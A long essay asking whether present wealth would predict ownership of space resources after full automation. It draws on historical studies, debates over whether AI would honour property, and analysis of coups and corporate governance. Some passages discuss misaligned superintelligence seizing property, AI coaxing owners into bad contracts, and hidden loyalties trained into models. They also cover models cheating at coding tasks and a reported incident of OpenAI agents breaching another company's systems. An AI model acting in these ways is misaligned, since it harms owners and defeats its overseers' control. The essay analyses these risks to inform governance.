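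The 1900 census did not record wealth, so Ager and colleagues assigned each son the typical wealth of men with his occupation in his county or state. A son with 5,000 acres and a neighbour with 50 could both count as farmers, so the finding shows that the sons recovered their social position, but not whether they recovered their fortunes. Both groups in the comparison also came from rich families. When the researchers compared Southerners with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, the Southerners had lost at least half their wealth by 1870, relative to the Northerners. About a quarter of that loss still showed among the sons in 1900 and about a tenth among the grandsons in 1940. The researchers attribute this persistence to the South's weaker economy, a disadvantage that faded more slowly than a family's own loss.

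The Chinese revolution went much further, because the Communists took the land as well. *Persistence through Revolutions*, a 2020 working paper by Alberto Alesina and four co-authors, used archival records, census data and household surveys to compare the descendants of the old elite with everyone else. The land reform and the later Cultural Revolution made families economically similar for a time. But almost half a century later, people whose grandparents had belonged to the elite earned 16 per cent more than others and had about 11 per cent more years of schooling. The paper found that families had passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that kin networks had survived.

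An income lead of 16 per cent is small compared with the gap between a landlord and a tenant, so China is an example of families regaining rank and hardly one of fortunes lasting. The lead reappeared after China had reopened its universities to competitive entry and allowed people to earn unequal incomes in markets again. Only then could the old elite's children make money from what their parents had taught them.

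### Claims that people sold

Even if nobody takes a claim away, its holder can sell it. Georgia's lotteries were open to almost every white man in the state, though some men had more draws than others, and winners could resell freely. *Peopling the Land by Lottery?* (Weiman 1991) describes how large slaveholders then bought up the best cotton land, often before they moved there, and small farming families ended up on poorer soil.

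The parcel boundaries lasted much longer than the lottery winners' ownership. Georgia had divided its land into parcels of 40 to 490 acres, with the size varying by area. In one small district of Thomas County, parcels were 490 acres on one side of a line and 250 on the other, and 34 years later about four in ten on each side were still their original size. *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2014), a preliminary draft, compares the lottery area with its surroundings, where officials had distributed land in other ways. Original parcel size predicted average farm size almost one for one for 50 to 80 years, and the effect took about 150 years to disappear. The farms were often the wrong size for what people wanted to grow, which Bleakley and Ferrie estimate reduced land values by about 20 per cent in 1880.

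The original division persisted here because bargaining was difficult. A farmer who wants a larger farm needs the plot next door, whose owner may not want to sell, and changing the typical farm size in a full grid requires many neighbours to trade at once. The initial division of a resource can therefore outlast all the original owners. Forecasts of the distribution of space resources should consider the boundaries of the first claims separately from their owners, because the boundaries may be a good predictor even if the list of owners is useless.

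Russia tried a more equal start in October 1992, when the government began offering every citizen, for a small fee, a privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Holders could exchange their vouchers for shares in a state company, put them into an investment fund or sell them. Prices rose more than twentyfold that year, eroding savings, and few people could judge what a share in a steelworks was worth. Many sold their vouchers for a little cash, and managers and traders with money and inside knowledge bought them up. Many others gave theirs to funds that later failed.

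The vouchers were only one cause of the concentration that followed. Workers and managers could buy a majority of their own company on favourable terms, and managers often gained control of the workers' shares later. Some of the largest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, in which banks lent the government money against its stakes in oil and metal companies and kept the stakes when it did not repay. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped that scheme. Proposals to forbid the sale of claims on space could have the same weakness, since people with political access may not need to buy anything from the public.

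### Six centuries of surnames

The longest record comes from Florence, where there was no lottery and no single shock. In *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) used surnames to link everyone recorded as living in the city in 1427 to residents of 2011. They call the later group "pseudo-descendants", since a shared surname doesn't prove descent. The elasticity of earnings between the two groups is about 0.04. This means that if people with one surname earned ten times as much as people with another in 1427, their namesakes in 2011 earned about 10 per cent more.

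That difference is small, but far larger than standard models would predict. If each of twenty generations passed on half of its advantage, only about a millionth would remain. For 0.04 to remain, each generation would have to pass on about 85 per cent. Barone and Mocetti suggest that there was almost no social mobility before industrialisation, and that grandparents and earlier ancestors may have influenced their descendants directly.

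The Florence result could arise even if no fortune lasted six hundred years. Suppose 95 of every 100 people with an old elite surname now earn the city's average income, and the other five are lawyers who earn three times as much. The group's average is then 10 per cent above the city's, although nobody in it has inherited any wealth from 1427. Something like this may have happened. According to VoxEU's *What’s your (sur)name?*, a column on the research, people today are more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths if their surname was common in the same profession in 1427. But an earlier draft of the research, *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2016), reports that real wealth persisted even more strongly than earnings, so property may have played a part too. Mistakenly linking unrelated people who share a surname would also tend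 to make persistence look weaker than it was.

Looking only at families that are still rich produces a much larger error. Suppose 1,000 rich families each have a 75 per cent chance of staying rich in every generation. After twenty generations, about three will have been rich the whole time. Studying only those three would suggest that rich families stay rich, even though 99.7 per cent of the original families stopped being rich at some point.

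Starting from later winners can lead to the opposite mistake. The historian C. Vann Woodward argued that the Civil War had stripped the South's ruling class of its economic foundations. As Ager and colleagues report, he cited a 1921 study of 254 Southern industrialists, which traced about 80 per cent of the new wealth to families that had owned no slaves. But only about a fifth of white households had owned slaves, so if their sons made up about a fifth of the new rich, they were represented in proportion to their numbers. They had lost their dominance but had not been ruined.

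### Which channels would remain without wages

The fading of the windfall from the Georgia lottery is weak evidence that an initial distribution would soon stop mattering under full automation, because the sons of winners and losers could both earn wages. An unskilled labourer in the region earned about 74 cents a day, or 148 dollars in a year of 200 working days. The 140 dollars that a winner's son might have inherited was less than one year's pay, and he and the loser's son both had decades of work ahead of them. Their earnings would have far exceeded the difference even if the winner's son had saved every cent. If neither could have earned anything, the winner's son would have had 140 dollars and the loser's son nothing, and no amount of effort by the loser's son would have closed the gap.

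The recovery of the old elites in China and the American South is equally weak evidence for persistence. These families returned to the top partly because they could still earn money by working. Under full automation, a family that lost three quarters of its capital to confiscation would have no salary to rebuild with. If all fortunes then grew at the same rate, its share of wealth would stay at about a quarter of what it had been. A levelling would last longer than any in the historical record, and so would a small group's seizure of everything.

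The other channels need separate treatment, as the table shows.

| Channel | Where it operated | If labour earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, schooling and professions | Oklahoma, China, Florence | No longer produces income |
| Earnings of people without property | Losers' sons in Georgia | Disappears, so latecomers can't catch up by working |
| Saving and holding on to wealth | Lottery winners in Georgia | Remains, and mistakes become harder to repair |
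| Marriage and networks | Slaveholding families | Remains for families whose relatives still own something |
| Sale of claims | Georgia, Russia | Remains unless the law prevents it |
| Cost of redrawing boundaries | Georgia | Remains, though AI may make bargaining cheaper |
| Law and confiscation | The American South, China, Russia | Remains, and its effects last longer |

It is unclear how much networks would still help after transformative AI. In the South they provided jobs, credit, spouses and influence over legislation, and only the jobs would clearly disappear. But relatives can lend only if they still have capital, so networks would do more for a family that lost its fortune alone than for a whole class that lost everything together.

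It is also unclear whether people would sell their claims more or less readily. AI advisers could tell ordinary holders what their claims are worth, which hardly anyone could do for a Russian voucher in 1992. But someone without wages or a state income would have to sell to buy food, even with good advice. A guaranteed income might therefore do as much as a better understanding of markets to keep ownership dispersed.

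After this sorting, the historical evidence doesn't support the idea that shares of wealth freeze by themselves. Patience, sale and confiscation have all rearranged ownership within a few decades, and none of them depends on wages. We can't infer from the studies above how often they would do so in an automated economy, because the frequency of wars and confiscations depends on who has power, and the studies provide no evidence about that.

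A closer comparison would be with families that lived on rents for many generations, such as aristocrats whose heirs could not legally sell the estate. Wages hardly mattered to them, so their fortunes rose and fell mainly through saving, marriage, law and seizure. None of these studies isolates such families, and we would probably learn more about full automation from one that did than from another study of surnames.

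## How to judge whether today's property claims would still be honoured

A forecast of wealth shares is useful only if someone still enforces property claims. Trammell and Patel assumed that someone would, and Patel has since clarified that they claimed only that ownership will concentrate if property survives full automation. This answers critics who read the essay as a promise that property will survive, but anyone predicting the actual distribution must still estimate how likely that is.

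### The case that property would not survive

*On Owning Galaxies* gives the bluntest argument that it won't hold. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Property rests on force. A title is an entry in a government database, and it means something only because the owner, a state or some other organisation can stop people from taking the thing.
2. A superintelligence would have more force than any owner or state.
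3. A misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to leave the universe to people, who might later replace it with another system.
4. A superintelligence that obeyed only its company's chief executive would give him no reason to step down when the board pointed out its legal right to dismiss him.
5. A benevolent superintelligence would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.
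6. Present holdings therefore tell us nothing about who will own what.

Step 5 needs more argument. A benevolent system might let people keep their homes and savings because they have built their lives around them. That reason hardly applies to galaxies, since nobody has made plans that depend on owning one.

### Alexander's reply

In the comments, Alexander agreed that property might not survive, but defended its survival as one of many possible scenarios. He accepted that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. He thought an AI that redistributed everything for the general good was possible but hard to build, and that companies had no reason to try to build one.

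Alexander's main objection is that the argument leaves out a likely kind of AI. Companies already publish specifications that describe how their models should behave, and they train the models to follow them. Alexander sees a strong possibility that a superintelligence would follow its specification in the spirit the company intended. The company would probably instruct it to serve users well, obey national law, avoid embarrassing the company and sometimes defer to the corporate board, which would include government representatives once officials grasped what was at stake. A good remote worker might get similar instructions. Alexander doubts that companies would have much time to change this approach between building AI that can do a remote worker's job and building superintelligence.

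The new economy would then grow out of the old one. Policymakers would get extremely good advice from their AI systems. Money could keep its value, partly because the people running companies and governments are rich and like the present order, and partly because nobody would have time to replace it.

A chief executive might secretly try to make the AI obey him, but Alexander thinks this would be very hard. He would have to replace the alignment team with loyal and extremely competent people, since a mistake could destroy the world, including him. They would probably need months to change every important model, without anyone telling the government. The company would also need a lead so large that all other companies and countries together could not stop it. If he waited too long, officials would be watching him as closely as they watch a foreign rival. If he started too early, he would have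 to keep the secret for years. He would also be risking prison when he could have become a trillionaire without doing any of this. Alexander compares him to a hospital chief executive who tries to get the hospital to poison the 1 per cent of patients he dislikes.

Other commenters were less reassured. One suggested that the executive could divide the plot into steps that each look harmless. For example, the company might define its specification as the latest document with its digital signature, and he could keep a copy of the signing key until he needed it. Another pointed out that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people. Alexander answered that Stalin could have his critics killed, whereas unhappy alignment researchers have repeatedly left to found competitors. A third asked what would stop a whole company from aligning its AI to its own interests at everyone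 else's expense, which wouldn't require anyone to betray their colleagues.

The *AI 2027* scenario, which Alexander recommended as a fuller account of his view, poses the most serious problem for a forecast based on shareholdings. In the version he cited, a small committee ends up controlling the AI, so shareholders would keep only what the committee let them keep. Alexander replied that a committee of existing business and government leaders would plausibly retain money for the same reasons such people retain it now. This is believable for bank deposits and houses, but less so for the largest AI fortunes, whose owners would be the committee's most obvious rivals.

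One commenter thought a board might divide control of a superintelligence in proportion to shareholdings, since shares are a ready-made rule and directors may feel accountable to shareholders. He put the overall probability at around 1 to 2 per cent. But people who had just seized control together might find it more natural to split it equally.

### AI that ignores human claims

Alexander's scenario requires AI to keep following its specification when nobody can force it to. The commenter who mentioned Stalin also objected that present models already cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't absorbed their instructions. Another commenter blamed training that rewards cheating, and noted that researchers have reduced the cheating by changing the prompts used in training. Both could be right, but neither observation shows what a system would do if it could safely take everything,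 because no present system has had that option.

Theory gives some reason to expect even selfish agents to respect property. The biologist John Maynard Smith modelled contests over territory as a game. Suppose a territory is worth 10 points, the loser of a fight loses 30 points, and each animal is equally often the first to arrive and the latecomer. If every animal fights only when it arrived first, each gains 5 points per encounter on average. Among such animals, one that always fought would average zero, because as a latecomer it would win 10 half the time and lose 30 the other half. One that never fought would average 2.5. Since both do worse than animals that respect the first arrival, that respect persists in this model without any police.

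But the calculation assumes that either animal might win. If a latecomer always wins and fighting reduces its payoff by only 1, it gains 9 by attacking and nothing by holding back. A superintelligence much stronger than its owners would be in this position, so it would need some other reason to hold back, such as the reaction of third parties.

### A state that seizes the companies

An AI that obeys national law protects owners only until the law changes. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, expects the state to turn on them. He pictures an automated country as a pyramid, with the state at the top, a thin layer of shareholders below it, and machines that do all the work at the bottom. The owners depend on the state to enforce their titles, but the state no longer needs the owners because it can give orders to the machines directly.

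In one scenario, a war breaks out and the state wants the factories. The owners go to court, but they have no army and no labour to withhold. The state arrests them and takes their shares. By the next day, generals and members of Congress sit on the board of an arms manufacturer, and the AI that runs it keeps building missiles because it is aligned.

The usual objection to predicting confiscation is that states which respect property do better than states which confiscate it. Borretti replies that this is because people stop working and investing when they expect to lose the proceeds, whereas aligned AI would work just as hard after a confiscation. His reply is good for domestic production, but confiscation may still deter foreign investment, and a government might confiscate before automation is complete, when it still needs people's cooperation. Borretti says the real disagreement is over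 how much political power the rich have, and that one post probably won't settle it.

Patel describes a recent conflict in which Anthropic refused to sell its AI to the US government on the government's terms. The government responded with a restriction that, if upheld, would require Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Palantir to keep Anthropic's models out of their Pentagon work. Patel calls this a threat to destroy a private business, although he thinks Anthropic could survive it today. The case shows that a government may use heavy pressure over AI even without a major war. It is weaker evidence of expropriation, because the dispute was about terms of sale and the shareholders kept their shares.

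Governments have compensated owners for some past seizures but not others. The United States took control of its railways in December 1917, compensated the owners and returned the lines in 1920. Slaveholders got almost no compensation after the Civil War. The government had a reason to treat railway owners well because the railways still needed private investors after 1920, but that reason would be much weaker under full automation.

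Borretti doesn't expect the officials to keep what they take. In a conflict, human leaders who need sleep and think slowly would delay decisions, so states that left more to AI would win. Eventually the remaining humans would have only ceremonial roles. This part of the argument depends on repeated conflict between states and no effective agreement to keep people in charge, and Borretti gives little evidence for either.

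### Owners who sign their property away

An AI could honour every contract and still end up with the property if it persuaded owners to accept contracts they didn't understand. *On Owning Galaxies* treats this as a sufficient objection, because people could not bargain with a superintelligence on anything like equal terms.

The cheap sale of Russia's privatisation vouchers is probably the nearest precedent among the cases in the previous section. With AI, the losses could be slower and harder to notice. An owner who lost 2 per cent of her holdings each year through slightly bad bargains, none of which looked like a swindle, would have 13 per cent left after one century and 0.2 per cent after three.

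Courts can cancel contracts that people obtain by deception, and owners could ask AI advisers to check the terms. Both defences depend on AI that is aligned with the owner or the court. The danger would largely disappear if everyone had an equally capable adviser aligned with them. But if only the rich could afford the best advisers, small owners would bear most of the losses and wealth would concentrate further.

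Property can also become unimportant while everyone continues to respect it. Beren (2024) uses the landed elites of the industrial revolution as a warning in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Capital had mostly meant farmland, and industrialization changed that. If an estate's rent stays constant while the economy grows fiftyfold, its share of total income falls to a fiftieth of what it was, even if the owner keeps all the land. Shares in today's AI companies could similarly lose importance if the most valuable assets after the transition are things that nobody owns yet.

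### Giving AIs property of their own

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages, own things and make contracts. He thinks this could give them a reason to leave human property alone, because they would have something to lose if confidence in property collapsed. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs.

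Assadi's main comparison is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would win a war over it. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. AIs might leave human property alone for the same reason, even if humans no longer produced anything, because each generation of AIs could expect a later one to make it obsolete.

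In episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Assadi cites Soviet Russia as evidence that mass expropriation is ruinous. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. According to Assadi, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. But a civil war was going on at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of confiscation.

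Russia is also a poor comparison because the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone. The case that matters is a strong group taking from a clearly separate weak one. The Georgia land lottery is closer to that, and it counts against Assadi. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers, who still trusted their own titles enough to farm and trade. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee harmed Americans considerably, because other tribes then trusted negotiations less and the Indian Wars got worse. But that harm arose in dealings with other outsiders, and property rights among the settlers did not collapse.

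Assadi considers three arrangements that AIs might prefer to the present one. The first is property for a single superintelligence, which would have no other agents to worry about. It could arise if AI improved its own software fast enough to leave everyone else behind. Whether that can happen depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software 2.8 times as efficient, and AI researchers running on it can then more than double the effort again. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient, and the process fizzles out.

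Based on recent history, Assadi thinks r is about equally likely to be above or below 1. But during an explosion, researchers would be limited to a fixed stock of chips and would have to generate all their own data. He therefore put the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent in an essay he last edited in January 2026. This estimate is his personal judgement, based on very noisy data, and much of his case depends on it.

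The other two arrangements would restrict property to AIs that are exceptionally good at cooperating, or to AIs in general. Assadi replies that even very rational agents have private information and trouble making binding promises. AIs could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in the enforcer. He also thinks that a war of all AIs against all humans is unlikely if humans and AIs belong to the same organisations, and that denying AIs any rights would make a split between the two groups more natural.

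Assadi accepts one clear example of total expropriation that benefited the takers. British settlers destroyed Tasmanian society in the nineteenth century. Some 12,000 years of isolation had left the Tasmanians with very little technology and no authorities who could negotiate. He concludes that the danger is greatest if humanity suddenly meets a powerful society of AIs, and smaller if AIs join the economy gradually.

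Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, questioned whether AIs would really fear being excluded next, since they could exclude only those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that every AI that might one day be obsolete would dislike that rule. Filan then asked about AIs so good that they would never become obsolete. Assadi thought weaker AIs might refuse to work for them at the old wages, but Filan replied that the stronger AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Both were unsure how easily the weaker AIs could deter this by threatening to destroy the hardware.

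Filan also asked why companies would build AIs that keep their own wages. Assadi expects companies either to train AIs to hand over their wages willingly or to keep a stake in what the AIs earn. Filan replied that anyone who can train an AI to do that can presumably train it to leave people alone, so property rights would add little safety. Assadi answered that the first AIs may be easy to align but their successors may drift from the first AIs' values, and property rights would matter then.

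AXRP's *44* (2025) covers a related proposal by the legal scholar Peter Salib, who would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue. Assadi says that Salib's version, written with Simon Goldstein, assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. The argument for it would therefore be much weaker under full automation. Assadi's version is meant to work even if people live entirely on income from their property.

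Even if Assadi is right, humans could eventually own a tiny share of the world's wealth. Suppose humans start with 99 per cent of all capital and AIs with 1 per cent, and the humans' capital grows at 5 per cent a year while the AIs' grows at 10 per cent. Without any theft, the AIs would own half after about 99 years, and humans would own less than 1 per cent after 200. Present wealth might still predict which humans were rich. AIs with political power could also vote for taxes on land or wealth that humans could not afford, which would shrink human fortunes without abolishing property.

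### Enforcing claims across galaxies

Distance makes claims in space harder to enforce, even if everyone on Earth respects them. Courts deter theft by punishing it afterwards. But as Forethought points out, if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and respond, and each would prefer to leave the response to others. The same delay weakens contracts. Someone on Earth who traded favours with a partner in the Andromeda galaxy might keep their side of the bargain for two million years before learning that the partner had never kept theirs.

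Conquest might be rare if defence is much easier than attack in space. That would help the people or machines who are there, but an owner on Earth would have no way to make them obey.

Forethought's August 2026 proposal develops an idea from a supplement to *AI 2040*. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence that enforces a short list of rules. It would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony and monitor the building of industry and new AIs. It would protect property, prevent attempts to destroy the universe or cause vast suffering, and stop probes from leaving without a copy of it. People in different star systems could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts they made with each other.

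This would require extreme reliability. If settlers occupied a thousand trillion star systems and each nightwatchman had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, about a thousand would fail. Identical nightwatchmen would all share any bug, but varying the designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Forethought also worries about surveillance and locking in bad rules, and would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

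A nightwatchman could preserve an allocation of galaxies for a very long time, but it would enforce whatever allocation its designers chose. Present wealth would predict that allocation only if the designers awarded claims in proportion to wealth or let rich people buy them. Forethought suggests delaying the first probes to allow time for reflection, which would also leave more time for the distribution of wealth to change before anyone fixed the claims.

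### How much present wealth would predict

Today's shares of wealth can predict shares of space resources only if all the conditions in the table hold. Each cell gives the probability that a condition holds if the ones above it do, followed by the probability that all the conditions up to that point hold. The probabilities are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Condition added | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist |
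|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not override human claims | 30%, leaving 30% | 70%, leaving 70% | 90%, leaving 90% |
| States and those who direct AI leave ownership in place | 30%, leaving 9% | 50%, leaving 35% | 80%, leaving 72% |
| Owners do not sign their property away | 60%, leaving 5% | 80%, leaving 28% | 95%, leaving 68% |
| Today's assets remain the valuable ones | 40%, leaving 2% | 50%, leaving 14% | 70%, leaving 48% |
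| Claims in space follow wealth, and someone enforces them | 5%, leaving 0.1% | 20%, leaving 3% | 50%, leaving 24% |

A reader interested only in wealth on Earth can stop at the fourth row, where the middle column still gives 14 per cent. Even the optimist concludes that present wealth probably won't determine who owns space.

A long chain of conditions can make almost anything look improbable, so later conditions should be given higher probabilities if the earlier ones make them more likely. For example, a government that had respected property throughout the transition might well sell claims in space to the highest bidder. Even if a condition fails, today's distribution keeps some predictive value, since a state that seizes a company may compensate its shareholders.

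A small chance can still matter a great deal to a rich person's prospects. Suppose a woman owns 100 times the average wealth and the probabilities in the middle column apply. If all the conditions hold, which has a probability of 2.8 per cent before rounding, she gets 100 average shares of space. If AI respects human claims but a later condition fails, suppose that everyone gets one equal share. If AI overrides human claims, nobody gets anything. Her expected holding is then about 3.5 average shares, against 0.7 for a person of average wealth, so her lead shrinks from a hundredfold to fivefold. Four fifths of her expected holding comes from the 2.8 per cent case. She may have good reason to care about that case, but it is too unlikely to be a good basis for predicting what will happen.

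## How to trace the effect of who directs AI on who gets what

In a fully automated country, whoever directed the machines could change the rules about who gets what, so some writers think forecasting wealth shares is the wrong place to start. Rulers can't easily change those rules today because they need other people. A dictator who wanted every farm would need soldiers to seize them, officials to keep the records and farmers to go on growing food. Each group can refuse or ask for something in return. AI could end this dependence abruptly through a coup, or gradually over decades without anybody planning it.

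### Coups that need few people

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle to seizing power, because a small group would no longer need thousands of people to cooperate.

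They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers with military AI that obeys him personally, regardless of the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a system that the armed forces later buy, and the system might pass that loyalty on when it helps build its successors. Or the leaders of an AI project could keep the most capable system for themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade on a scale no opponent could match.

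A plot is more likely to stay secret if fewer people take part. If it needs 200 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 13 per cent. If AI does the work of 190 of them, leaving 10, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real plotters recruit people they trust and watch what the others do.

A head of state would probably find a coup easier than a chief executive would. The difficulties Alexander raised about a chief executive's conspiracy come largely from having to hide it, whereas a president can openly order weapons that obey presidential commands. A hidden loyalty would also have to survive the buyer's tests, and rival states and companies would have AI of their own.

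A coup would not by itself determine who gets what. The new ruler might let shareholders keep their companies to reassure foreign investors, give those companies to supporters, or pay everyone the same income.

### Losing influence without a coup

Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) is about governments that nobody overthrows. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens because they can do without their taxes and skills. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on states and companies generally.

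Suppose a government spends 10 billion dollars on schools, and this raises the output of future workers by 40 billion. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets 12 billion back, so even one that cared only about revenue would pay for the schools. If AI reduces the gain in output to 10 billion, the government gets back only 3 billion. It would then pay only if it cared about the pupils or feared losing their parents' votes. A company that trains junior staff because it will need senior ones later makes a similar calculation.

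Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has put much of the revenue into a fund for its citizens. But its government still needed people to work as teachers, soldiers and tax officials. Norway's history therefore shows that voters can control a government that has little need for their taxes, but it is weaker evidence that they could control one that didn't need them for anything.

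Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the argument further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed people to function. Each company or ministry that replaces people with AI may have good reason to, since its competitors are doing the same. People could lose influence over all these institutions together without anyone deciding to take it from them.

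The loss might be hard to see. If ten officials in a tax office must approve 10,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, each official has about 29 seconds per decision. The law still requires their signatures, but they can't be exercising much judgement. An office that gave them more time would fall behind.

Competition between states could have a similar effect on spending. Suppose two rival economies start at the same size and earn 30 per cent a year on their machines. One government spends a fifth of that income on its citizens, the other spends a twentieth, and both reinvest the rest. After fifty years the second economy is about six times as large as the first. If military strength follows economic size, the first government will come under pressure to spend less on its citizens, even if every voter and official dislikes the idea. The pressure would be much weaker if defence were far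 cheaper than attack, or if the two states could agree on a minimum level of spending on citizens and check that both kept to it.

One objection is that people can delegate work without losing control, as a shareholder who leaves everything to a manager can still dismiss her. If AI systems were aligned with citizens and explained their decisions honestly, citizens could overrule them on the few matters that citizens cared about. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that aligning each system would be enough, because the systems would be serving institutions that had stopped responding to people. Their doubt seems right for a ministry under heavy competitive pressure, but less convincing for a secure country that still holds real elections.

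This process could leave property ownership unchanged. A woman might keep her shares and her vote while a growing part of the economy's output went to computing, defence and new factories, and less went to things she would have chosen. A forecast of wealth shares would show no change in her position.

### Whether wealth buys control of AI

Causation may also run the other way, since a very unequal distribution of wealth could determine who directs AI. Trammell and Patel write that many people have long worried that the rich will steer policy or technology to suit themselves.

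The same total wealth can buy more influence when fewer people hold it. Suppose a rule about AI would bring one billionaire 2 billion dollars and cost ten million people the same total, or 200 dollars each. He could sensibly spend a billion dollars lobbying for it, while none of them would gain much from fighting it, because one person's effort hardly affects the result. AI might help the ten million by making it almost free to organise, but it might also help the billionaire by letting him use as many AI lobbyists as he could pay for.

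Funders of the leading AI companies have gained less control than one might expect. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Ties Up Loose Ends as Wall Street Awaits IPO*, and emails from 2017 show that he wanted to become its chief executive as part of the deal. He left in 2018 without the job. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion and owns 27 percent of OpenAI. Besides the shares, it received mostly commercial benefits, such as part of OpenAI's revenue and, until 2026, the role of sole cloud provider for OpenAI's products. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and its founders will still have the deciding vote on most shareholder matters when it goes public.

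Someone with enough money, however, can start an AI company instead of buying votes in someone else's. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, which now belongs to his company SpaceX. SpaceX's recent stock-market listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Suppliers may have influence too. Anthropic plans to spend 111 billion dollars on Google's cloud services and 110 billion on Amazon's, according to figures thezvi quotes from its listing prospectus. Both suppliers also own shares in Anthropic, but these carry almost no votes. Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, which may give the suppliers leverage, though it is hard to tell from outside whether they use it.

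These cases suggest that access to capital limits who can build a leading AI system, and that the terms of the investment determine who directs it. Anthropic's founders raised most of the money from other people and kept the votes. Founders might find that harder if only five or six investors in the world could finance such a company, because those investors could insist on votes as well as shares. So a more unequal distribution of wealth could change who directs AI even without political bribery.

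### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel accept that revolutions may become much easier to suppress when an army consists of robots, but they reject the argument that democracy must end when labour loses its value. They trace that argument to the economists Acemoglu and Robinson and to Ben Garfinkel. Roughly, the argument is that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to a mass of workers who could organise, so if AI takes that power away, workers will lose their political power too.

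Trammell and Patel answer that "real power" can come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy, and that the second kind may remain widespread when the first is gone. A disgruntled worker might threaten to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year. This is illegal blackmail today, but they regard that as a political obstacle, since the technology would allow it. They hope for a milder version that gives people enough power to demand a say in laws but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this to how people started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit, instead of returning to the fields or giving up on fitness.

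This is a good reply to the claim that democracy can't outlive labour, but a weak reason to expect democracy to survive. A strike harms an employer only while it lasts, and the workers can end it as soon as they reach an agreement, whereas nobody can call off an epidemic. If a million people could start one, and one in 100,000 did so each year, there would be ten epidemics a year. Governments would have strong reason to take this ability away from everyone, and AI surveillance would help them do it. Such threats also serve private demands more easily than public ones, as the example of the worker with the virus shows, whereas an election combines many people's wishes.

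The power to block an action is more promising than the power to cause destruction. For example, an automated army could be designed so that it can't act inside the country without the consent of several separately elected bodies. Citizens would then have some of the power that soldiers had in Moscow in 1991, without needing a virus. But somebody with power would have to agree to build such a system, whereas workers' bargaining power arose as a by-product of their work.

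### Tracing control at OpenAI and Anthropic

The easiest way to map who controls AI now is to follow one change through a company. Suppose a chief executive wants his company's best model to obey him even where its published instructions forbid it. Somebody has to make the change, and somebody else may have to approve it. Others may be able to stop the release or dismiss him if they find out in time. Owning shares gives someone control over the model only if it comes with one of these powers.

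OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the principles on which they train their models, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in what it calls a constitution. Employees write these documents and train the models on them, so the people best placed to change the principles all work for the chief executive, and everyone else has less direct control.

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI's public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured, sets out the terms. As long as the Foundation keeps a special class of stock, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them, though the memorandum doesn't describe that power as exclusive. On questions of safety and security, the company's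 directors must consider only its mission, not what shareholders would earn.

The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Our chief executive's edit would need the committee's approval only if it counted as a matter of safety and security. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase, according to *Sept 2026 update* (2026), a critical review by the campaigners Not For Private Gain.

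The committee has real power, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no resistance. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible. It is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. A committee of part-time directors could easily miss a careful edit to one model's instructions, given that OpenAI itself missed the conduct of some 700 agents for about a week.

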